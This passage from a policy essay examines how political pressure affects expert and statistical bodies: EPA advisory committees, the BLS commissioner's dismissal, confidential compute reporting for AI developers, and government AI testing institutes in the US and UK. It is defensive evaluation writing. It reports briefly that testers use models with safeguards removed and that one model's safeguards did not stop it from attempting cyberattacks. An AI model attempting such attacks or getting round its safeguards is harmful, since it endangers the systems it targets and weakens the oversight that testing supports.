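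The 2026 ruling gives little sign of such doubts so far. The judges knew that most members had changed between the two reviews and still counted the unanimous advice in Regan's favor. But Regan had also relied on new studies and a fresh weighing of the old ones. The judges deferred mainly to him as administrator, because Congress had told him to use his judgment, and they checked whether he had explained it. They added that 9 was not the only limit the evidence could support.

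Courts will probably keep deferring to well-explained decisions while giving less weight to a committee's mere agreement. If Cox's committee recommended a return to 12, Zeldin would have its support, but he would still have to explain why the studies that persuaded the previous committee no longer mattered. A later administrator who wanted a limit of 8 would have to explain rejecting the advice of Cox's committee. Dismissing the committee first would be easier, so the legal weight of its advice gives each administration a reason to control the membership.

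### Rules that might have stopped the cycle

Fixed terms did not protect the members, some of whom had two or three years left when the EPA dismissed them in 2025. Congress could forbid dismissal except for misconduct or a serious conflict of interest, and let members stay after their terms expire until the administrator names a successor. Without the second rule, an administrator can let a committee run out of members. The EPA's children's health committee has been inactive since all its members' terms expired in February 2026, according to Borst.

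Staggered terms would prevent a new administration from replacing everybody at once. All seven members of the present clean-air committee serve the same term, from 2026 to 2028. If members served seven years and one seat opened each year, a president could not appoint a majority until the fourth year. But seven years is a long time for a busy scientist to serve, and a mistaken appointment would last just as long.

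Outside nominations could further limit an administrator's choice. For example, the National Academy of Sciences might offer three names for each scientific seat, and state agencies might do the same for each state seat. Industry groups could object that many Academy members depend on federal grants, which was Pruitt's original complaint. A conflict-of-interest rule covering both grants and company employment would partly address this objection. Members could disclose these ties and sit out discussions of their own research or their employer's products.

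None of these rules would have protected the particle panel from being disbanded in 2018, because the law did not require the EPA to have one. In July 2026, former committee members and their sponsors asked for such a panel in every review of an air-quality limit (Environmental Protection Network, *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments*, 2026). Congress could require such panels by law.

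Protection from dismissal would also have kept Wheeler's appointees in place after 2021, and Regan might have had to lower the limit against the advice of some of them. The holdover's change of position on the limit of 12 shows that new evidence can persuade an adviser without a change of administrator, but one member's example doesn't show how the others would have voted.

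## Independent statistical agencies and compulsory data about AI, 2002 to 2026

The EPA's science advisers had fixed terms, but two administrations dismissed them. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a weak jobs report. Later that day, President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, who was in the second year of her four-year term.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is a statistical agency, a government unit whose main task is to collect data and publish statistics, not to regulate. It depends on employers and households to answer its questions honestly, and on the public to believe the results. Governments that want regular figures on AI companies would also need honest answers and public trust in the results.

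### How the law protects official statistics

People who use official statistics worry that politicians will delay or alter bad news, while the companies that supply the data worry that their answers will reach a tax inspector, a regulator or a competitor.

Several rules address the first worry. The president appoints the BLS commissioner, with the Senate's consent, to a four-year term, so a commissioner often serves into the next president's term. The Bureau announces its release dates long in advance, which prevents anyone from quietly holding back a bad report until after an election. Career staff compile the figures. According to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025), the commissioner has no role in producing the payroll estimates and sees them only shortly before release.

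The president's economic advisers also see the jobs figures early, under a 1985 directive that forbids officials to comment on them before publication. In June 2018 Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the numbers, about an hour before a strong report came out. Traders took the tweet as a sign that the figures would be good.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 addresses the second worry. Its statistical-use-only rule legally forbids using data given for statistics to regulate, tax or prosecute the person or firm that gave them. An employee who willfully breaks the rule can be imprisoned for up to five years and fined up to $250,000.

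The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, previously lacked such protection. In 1991 Justice Department lawyers concluded that an older statute required the EIA to give other federal agencies, including antitrust investigators, the confidential data it collected from companies. Oil companies then had to consider that their answers might help the government build a case against them.

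In December 2018, Congress reenacted the confidentiality law as part of the Evidence Act. The act also required statistical agencies to publish relevant and timely figures, make them accurate, stay objective, and protect the trust of those who supply the data. A 2024 regulation, often called the trust regulation, required their parent departments to let the agencies decide what to publish and when. But it set no penalty for a department that interfered, and it could not take away the president's power to dismiss a commissioner.

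Congress can also withdraw a promise of confidentiality. During the Second World War, it suspended the confidentiality of census answers, and historians found in 2007 that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

### Voluntary and compulsory surveys

Even when a statistical agency promises confidentiality, companies can decline to reply unless the law requires them to. The BLS payroll survey is voluntary under federal law, and by 2025 about 43 percent of sampled employers took part, down from roughly 60 percent a decade earlier. The Census Bureau's economic census, held every five years, is compulsory. The census law sets a fine of up to $500 for a company that refuses to answer and up to $10,000 for one that deliberately gives false answers. Prosecutions are very rare, and either fine would be negligible for a large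 technology company.

Canada has tried both compulsory and voluntary response on the same kind of questionnaire. In 2006 about 94 percent of households returned the compulsory long census form. The government replaced it with a voluntary survey in 2011, and the response rate fell to 69 percent. Statistics Canada withheld the results for about a quarter of municipalities because too few people had answered. After a new government made the form compulsory again in 2016, the rate rose to 98 percent.

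Compulsion produces more answers, at least from households, but the Canadian figures don't show whether the extra answers were truthful. When a company would prefer to avoid a question, the promise about how officials will use the answer may matter more than a small fine.

### Why the jobs figures change

The payroll figure comes from about 120,000 employers, who report how many people they paid in the middle of the month. Many miss the deadline, so the Bureau publishes a first estimate from roughly 60 to 70 percent of the expected reports and revises it twice as more arrive. By the second revision it usually has more than 90 percent.

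Late reports can greatly change the headline figure for job growth because it is a small change in a very large total. Suppose the country had 159 million jobs last month. Employers with 65 percent of the jobs in the sample report on time, and their payrolls have grown by 0.09 percent. Applied to the whole country, this gives 143,000 new jobs. The remaining employers then report that their payrolls shrank by 0.14 percent. The combined growth is 0.65 × 0.09 − 0.35 × 0.14, or 0.0095 percent, which is 15,000 jobs. The late reports have lowered the estimate of total employment by less than a tenth of a percent, but they have lowered the estimate of job growth by about nine-tenths.

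Something similar happened in the summer of 2025. The table shows the Bureau's successive estimates of the jobs added each month.

| | June 6 report | July 3 report | August 1 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 139,000 | 144,000 | 19,000 |
| June | | 147,000 | 14,000 |
| July | | | 73,000 |

The August report cut the previous figures for May and June by 125,000 and 133,000 jobs, or 258,000 together. The Bureau attributed these unusually large revisions to additional reports and to recalculated seasonal adjustments, which remove the effects of regular events such as school holidays. Sampling error would have remained even if every report had arrived. The Bureau's 90 percent confidence interval for a monthly change was plus or minus about 136,000 jobs, so July's figure was compatible with a small loss or with healthy growth.

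Once a year the Bureau also compares its voluntary survey with unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers must file. In August 2024 this comparison suggested that the survey had overstated that March's employment by 818,000. The final correction was about 600,000, or 0.4 percent of all jobs.

### What the White House alleged

Trump said McEntarfer had "faked" figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new report was rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad. As evidence, he cited the 818,000 correction and a later one of 112,000 for August and September 2024.

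The dates are evidence against his claim. The Bureau announced the first correction in August 2024 and the second on November 1, four days before the election. Someone who wanted to help Harris would have withheld both. The White House also sent a mixed message on the day of the dismissal. According to the news report reprinted by the American Statistical Association, Stephen Miran, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, partly blamed the poor jobs numbers on uncertainty over taxes and tariffs, which makes sense only if the slowdown was real.

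Some Republicans supported the dismissal, including Senator Roger Marshall, who had complained about the revisions for a year. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term, called it groundless. At least 23 professional associations and other organizations issued statements in response. The association's researchers found articles in 86 news outlets within four days. They had found barely half a dozen articles on the forced reassignment of the head of the Department of Agriculture's economic research agency in 2018, and about eight on the 2005 firing of the director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, who had refused to alter a summary of a survey on traffic stops.

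The attention may have helped block E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, the first nominee to succeed McEntarfer. Antoni had suggested publishing jobs figures quarterly instead of monthly. Several Republican senators refused to meet him, and the White House withdrew his nomination on September 30. In early 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the BLS since 2015. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026) reported that former officials were relieved by the choice, but on February 9 the Senate's list of pending nominees still did not include him.

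The law had given McEntarfer little protection. The 1884 statute governing her post sets the commissioner's term at four years "unless sooner removed". Peggy Carr, who headed the government's education statistics agency, had a six-year term, but the administration put her on leave in February 2025 with more than two years left.

### Did the figures suffer, or only trust in them?

The best evidence that nobody tampered with the jobs figures is that the bad news continued after McEntarfer left. On September 5, under an acting commissioner, the Bureau reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. Four days later it announced that its survey had probably overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000.

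The separation between the commissioner and the staff who compile the data probably explains much of this. A new commissioner who wanted a more favorable number would have to involve many people, and Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, told Bloomberg Tax that whistleblowers would expose any meddling. Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist who once advised the White House, thought the Bureau had kept its integrity so far. Both worked under earlier administrations and could not observe the agency from inside, but the published figures are consistent with their views.

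Most of the other problems with the data came from a lack of money and staff. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) estimates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lost 22 percent of its staff after the 2024 fiscal year. Thirteen of its 36 leadership posts were vacant, including three of the five in the office responsible for employment figures. The Bureau stopped collecting prices in some places and elsewhere suspended collection for about 15 percent of its consumer price index sample. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said economists with doctorates were doing work normally done by field staff.

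These cuts began before the dismissal. The Bureau's budget had lost about 14 percent of its purchasing power since 2009, and the administration asked Congress for another 8 percent cut in real terms. The administration also disbanded the outside committees that advised the BLS on its methods. A smaller sample makes a price index less precise without biasing it toward either party. But people who already suspect manipulation could still see it in an error that a full staff would have caught.

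The loss of trust caused by the dismissal is harder to estimate. Employers may stop answering a voluntary survey they no longer respect. More missing reports would make revisions larger, which would seem to confirm the president's complaint. Response rates began falling years before 2025, so a further fall would not by itself prove that the dismissal was responsible.

### Greece's chief statistician

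Andreas Georgiou took over Greece's new statistical authority in 2010, after earlier governments had badly understated the country's borrowing. He served a full five-year term but was in court for much longer. In November 2010 his office put the 2009 budget deficit at 15.4 percent of national income, up from an April estimate of 13.6 percent. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the new figure without reservations, after repeatedly refusing to do so with earlier Greek figures.

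Critics accused Andreas Georgiou, who had headed Greece's statistical agency, of inflating the deficit to justify the harsh terms of the country's international loans. Prosecutors pursued the charge for years, although courts and investigating judges rejected it several times. In 2017 an appeals court instead convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by his agency's board, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The European code for statisticians makes the head of an agency solely responsible for its methods and releases, so he had good reason to think he needed no vote. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial because its highest court had ignored his request to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

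Greek politicians could not easily change the statistician's figure, even though they could punish him, because Eurostat checked it and lenders relied on it. No higher body like Eurostat checks the BLS's figures, so their reliability depends more on its own staff and on the banks and universities that would notice if the figures stopped fitting other evidence.

### Proposals to collect data about AI

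In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, proposed that governments continuously measure the abilities and effects of AI systems, because laws based on occasional reviews fall behind the technology. They suggested starting with pilot projects. Government staff could do part of this work using published research and systems on the market, but only the developers know how much computing power they use or what goes wrong inside their companies.

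In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to require quarterly reports from any company that planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or to acquire a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Such a cluster running at full speed would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than twelve days. The department would then have sent the company questions about safety tests and security against theft. It expected no more than 15 companies to report. The proposal depended on the executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025, and it never took effect.

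The proposal came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, so companies would have reported to a regulator. California chose a similar arrangement for accidents. Since January 2026, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek fines from large developers that fail to report. The office is to publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027.

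Effects on jobs are difficult to count even when employers cooperate. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of AI. New York had already added a question about automation to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs, but in the first months no employer said automation was the cause.

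That could mean AI had caused no mass layoffs in New York, or that companies preferred not to cite AI in a public document. Managers may also not know whether AI caused a layoff. If a firm adopts AI in the same quarter that its sales fall and then dismisses 200 people, nobody can say exactly how many would have kept their jobs without AI. The Census Bureau asks businesses a simpler question, whether they have recently used AI, and the share answering yes rose from under 4 percent in fall 2023 to about 9 percent in mid-2025. Economists can compare such figures with employment records without asking anyone what caused a layoff.

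### The survey of data centers

The US government has come closest to a compulsory statistical survey connected with AI on the subject of electricity use. Utilities need to know how much power data centers will draw, and researchers have had to estimate it from limited data. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), which calls for mandatory reporting, notes that estimates of the energy used by one query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

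Voluntary surveys have had mixed results at best. Texas officials sent data-center companies a survey about water and electricity, and fewer than a third replied, according to Martinez (2026) in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*. The replies covered 92 facilities, and a state legislator called the participation "pretty pathetic". The officials also had trouble contacting companies because the state had no complete list of operators, as Martin (2026) reported in *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. Without such a list, an agency can't calculate how much of the industry is missing from its data or penalize companies it doesn't know about.

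The EIA has been moving carefully since 2024, when it used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily stopped the survey. The EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and start again by seeking public comment.

In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies of data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April 9 letter that the legal approval for the pilots required them to be voluntary. In the same letter, EIA (2026) promised a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, and then a mandatory national survey.

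The formal proposal appeared on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go each year to data centers designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. The EIA expects 1,400 responses, each taking about nine hours to prepare, and would publish only combined figures under the confidentiality law. The notice does not specify whether companies would have to respond. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the EIA wants to run the survey that year.

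Warren and Hawley asked for the survey, but they want more from it than national totals. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) says the information is necessary to hold companies accountable, including for their pledges to pay a fair share of utility costs. National totals cannot show whether a particular company has kept its pledge. If the EIA gave the senators a named company's answers, it would break the promise of confidentiality it made when it collected them.

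Other measures are mainly meant for accountability. In March, Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would have operators report their energy and water use to the states or to the EPA, which can regulate them. Grid regulators are also setting up a register of customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

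The same report says that a law Congress passed on December 1 requires the EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, its existing annual survey of the electricity industry. A Senate draft of the law, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on collecting data about "computational load entities". EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that Trump signed the law on December 3. Utilities fill in Form 861, and the EIA publishes most of their answers by name. The government may therefore soon have public figures on data centers from utilities, as well as confidential figures from the companies that use the power.

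### A compulsory return on computing power

Suppose Congress ordered every frontier developer to report each quarter how much computing power it had used to train each model. Suppose also that a safety law imposed costly duties on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One company has used 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a model. The main training run took 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> of these, and the rest went into generating training data and refining the model afterward.

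If the return goes to the safety regulator, the company's lawyers have a strong reason to argue that only the main run counts. The company then reports 0.9, and the model escapes the duties. The regulator may not learn that there was a question about what to include. If the return goes to a statistical agency under a statistical-use-only rule, the company gains nothing by leaving out the rest, and an engineer can fill in 1.4. But a statistician who sees that the model is over the limit would commit a felony by telling the regulator.

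Officials could still use the statistical version to learn how fast training runs are growing, whether 10<sup>26</sup> is a sensible place for the limit, and how many inspectors they might need. They could not use it to identify a company that was breaking the law. Officials do use data from power plants' chimney monitors for enforcement, but there they rely more on instruments and audits than on companies' candor.

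If a company files separate returns with the regulator and the statistical agency, and has told the regulator 0.9, it will hesitate to tell the statistician 1.4, because the regulator could demand the copy in the company's own files. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand a paper company's copies of its census returns, even though the Census Bureau could not have handed over the originals. Congress protected such copies the following year. A law on AI statistics would need the same clause, but it should leave the regulator free to ask for the underlying records under its own powers, so that a company cannot hide evidence by including it in a survey.

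Data can more safely flow from regulators to statistical agencies. Under the Evidence Act, other agencies are generally expected to give statistical agencies the data they ask for, so statisticians could use a regulator's files without giving it anything confidential in return. Companies would not have to fill in two forms, but any evasions in the regulator's data would carry over into the statistics.

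*Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) reviewed experiments on surveys of individuals and found that promises of confidentiality improved the answers when the questions were sensitive but otherwise made little difference. A count of operations near a legal limit is sensitive, but a promise may reassure companies less than it does individuals. Companies answer through lawyers, who know that Congress can change the law and that a leak to a competitor could cost more than a fine. A developer that distrusts the government for other reasons may answer less frankly under any confidentiality rule.

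American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but this protection excludes accidents and crimes. A similar system could encourage AI developers to report near misses. It would work less well for reports of how much computing power developers use, because using too much is seldom an accident, and because the aviation regulator has radar and inspectors to find unreported violations.

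### Publishing totals for a handful of companies

A statistical agency that keeps every form secret can still reveal a company's data through the totals it publishes. If a few developers report their computing power and the agency publishes the sum, the second-largest developer can subtract its own figure to estimate the largest one's.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company | 50 | 60 |
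| Second-largest company | 30 | 37 |
| All others together | 20 | 3 |
| Published total | 100 | 100 |
| Second-largest company's estimate of the largest | 70 | 63 |
| Error in the estimate | 40% | 5% |

Statistical agencies commonly withhold a total if a competitor could use it to estimate a company's figure too closely, for example to within 15 percent. Under that rule, the agency could publish the first total but not the second. It would also have to check its other tables, because if it published figures for cloud providers and for the whole industry, readers could subtract one from the other to recover the withheld number.

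The EIA has less difficulty with a national total from 1,400 data centers, though a county with a single large campus raises the same problem. For frontier developers, the agency could publish ranges instead of exact totals, or add cloud companies to the group, but the figures would be less informative about the most capable models. It could also ask the companies for permission, which the confidentiality law allows. One refusal might block the total, because the companies that agreed could combine their figures and work out what the company that refused had reported.

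Keeping the regulator from identifying a company is harder still. Suppose the statistical agency announces that developers trained six models above the legal limit, but the regulator has received notices for only five. The regulator then knows that somebody has failed to report. If the survey covered a thousand companies, this would be a useful warning that exposed nobody. But if it covered only six, and five had each filed one notice, the regulator would have strong reason to suspect the sixth. The agency could protect that company by delaying publication for two years, but by then the company may have replaced the model.

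## Government bodies that test AI models, 2023 to 2026

Counting the models trained above a legal limit, as a statistical agency could, would not show whether any of them would help a stranger break into a power company's computers. Finding that out requires testing the models on the task. In November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British and American governments each announced a public institute for this kind of testing.

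Both institutes have since changed their names and narrowed their missions. Each is a small office inside a larger department, and neither can stop a model's release or force a developer to hand one over.

### What happens in a test

Testing a model before release starts with a voluntary agreement. The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

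Developers often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can find out how much it could help someone who got around those safeguards. An ordinary chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but testers learn little from the refusal about whether the model could explain it. Specialists from other agencies join the testing, some of which can take place in classified facilities. The testers then report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix.

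Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The US center tests these models after release and publishes the results. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, NIST (2026) compared American and Chinese models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91 percent, and a model rated 200 points higher has a chance of about 76 percent.

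A single scale helps officials who want to know how far behind China is, but it is less useful for judging danger, because a model with a mediocre overall score may still be good at one harmful task. NIST also found that GLM-5.2 might resist attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who run their own copy can bypass safeguards anyway.

The center released this assessment on July 17, 2026, a month after the model came out. Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, on August 14, so the assessment described the company's latest model for about four weeks.

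Some tests measure "uplift", or how much better people do at a task when a model helps them. Researchers can give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how well each group does. Such studies address officials' concerns more directly than a score on a set of problems, but they need many volunteers and take longer. The center has published draft guidance on these studies and is taking comments until February 22, 2027, according to NIST.

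### Who can stop a release?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person, including the company's own staff, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The government's testing center did not make that decision. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders could not examine the reasons for it.

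The department withdrew the controls before the end of the month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The testing center seems to have examined the model only days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the evaluations had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision. The government had shown that it could block a model, and it had staff who could test one, but no rule required those with the power to block a model to consider the testers' findings.

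An executive order of June 2, 2026, created a more regular but voluntary procedure. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of these tests and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

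The center has a little leverage through government purchasing. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models before purchase. A company that wants federal customers has a reason to cooperate, though it could give up those customers and still sell the model to everyone else.

EU law goes much further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. A developer has no right to refuse an evaluation, but the Commission still needs staff or outside experts to carry it out.

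### The US center under two presidents

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, a measurement agency that does not regulate. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on them.

In June 2025 Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name. He said that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The renamed center was to be the industry's main contact in government and to argue against burdensome foreign rules on American technology. It kept its testing work, focusing on cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The change affected the center's legitimacy more than its methods, because a body that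 lobbies for American companies abroad is less obviously a neutral judge of their products.

The center had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because it was hostile toward Anthropic. But the Commerce Department said that it had decided on someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Neither account mentions any fault in his work.

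His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

The center's work also became less public. In May the department removed its web page about the new testing agreements without explanation, and in June the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish where possible, because companies and researchers build on its findings. He noted that under the new executive order the director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share results with them.

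The ban was not complete. NIST's list of the center's work includes assessments from after June of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the last done jointly with the UK institute. The Kimi K3 study found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the center no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, a subject assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan.

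Since the renaming in 2025, every model named as the subject of an evaluation on NIST's list has been Chinese. There are good reasons to keep some results on American models private, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone else do the same. But readers who see only the weaknesses of foreign models can't tell whether the center is equally hard on domestic ones. The center could publish the overall results for American models and leave out the dangerous details.

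### Moving closer to the president

In September President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center's reporting lines changed next. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave Commerce for the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center about six months earlier. On November 8, the Associated Press quoted two anonymous former officials as saying that the center's officials had been asked to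 report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026)).

Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. They have a good argument in the events of June, because the people who decided about Mythos and Fable were close to the president and the testers were not. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need for the change. But Congress sets the center's budget, so the president's interest can bring it more money only if legislators agree.

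Critics fear that the White House will change or play down findings to please technology companies. The center had already lost much of its independence while its staff were still at NIST, where the White House could remove its director and suppress its reports. The informal arrangement also has no written rule on who may see a draft or ask for changes. Allen Astin could defend his laboratory in 1953 with a published record of how it had tested the batteries. The center would have no such record if it were accused of softening a finding about an American model.

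### Bills to put the center into law

No statute defines the center's duties, so a commerce secretary can rewrite them, as Lutnick did in 2025. Transformer describes two attempts in Congress to change this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would write the center's current tasks into law and authorize $20 million for it. Its sponsors wanted more money, but House rules capped the amount. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million, but most Democrats disliked its limits on state AI laws. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

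The smaller bill would also order a study of whether the center should leave NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth and a tester may have to recommend delaying a profitable product. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and long experience with secret work.

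A statute would make it harder to abolish the center quietly and might attract staff who want a stable job. It would not guarantee funding, since the Office of Technology Assessment closed while its statute remained in force. A duty to test models would not protect a director from dismissal or give the center the right to publish, so Congress would have to write those protections separately.

### The UK institute

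The UK institute has far more money than the US center and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press puts the US center's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times as much money, but it counts $15 million for the US center this year, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

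Britain's AI Safety Institute also has no statute of its own and works within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US center moved in a similar direction four months later. But the British institute kept publishing research and Inspect, free software that other testers use to run evaluations.

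The UK institute's findings also appear in the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on their new models' abilities and risks. Transformer found that the reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none from the US center. The difference in staff may explain this. The US center may also have found weaknesses that the developers agreed not to mention, so the comparison is better evidence of openness than of skill.

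The British institute is close to political power as well. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its results inform regulators' work. So a testing body can have the attention of the head of government and still publish its findings. British ministers may be more willing to allow this because most of the companies whose products the institute criticizes are American. A damaging finding about a large British employer would be a harder test of that willingness.

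### Panels that weigh the evidence

Three groups of experts assess research on AI without testing models themselves. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Britain chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments can comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text, whereas the IPCC's summaries need governments' approval.

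The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The panel must summarize the policy-relevant evidence each year without prescribing policy. Its worldwide membership should give it more legitimacy in countries with no frontier developers or testing institute, but a yearly summary will always lag behind the newest models.

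The European Commission appoints the EU's scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members, all independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk. The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model. Neither of the other panels has such a direct route from a scientific concern to an official decision.

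The table puts the six questions from the opening section to these five bodies.

| | US center | UK institute | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | Commerce Department, subject to the White House | UK government | UK government chose the chair | General Assembly | European Commission |
| Who pays? | Congress | UK government | Mainly the UK government | UN | European Commission |
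| Who holds the data? | Developers | Developers | Mostly published research | Mostly published research | Developers, but the Commission can demand it |
| Who gives the final verdict? | Developers or senior officials | Developers | Writers, on the evidence only | Panel, on the evidence only | European Commission |
| What does the law protect? | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | No specific protection | Mandate from a UN resolution | Independence and the right to raise an alert |
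| What happened under pressure? | Lost a director and much of its freedom to publish | Ministers narrowed its mandate | Little tested | Went ahead despite US opposition | Little tested |

The International AI Safety Report can state any conclusion, but it draws mostly on what developers and researchers have chosen to publish. Testers at the US center can examine an unreleased model with its safeguards off, but others decide whether to publish the results. The EU's arrangement could combine access to models with a public decision, if the Commission is willing to act on an alert.

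### A clearinghouse, licensed verifiers or an industry body

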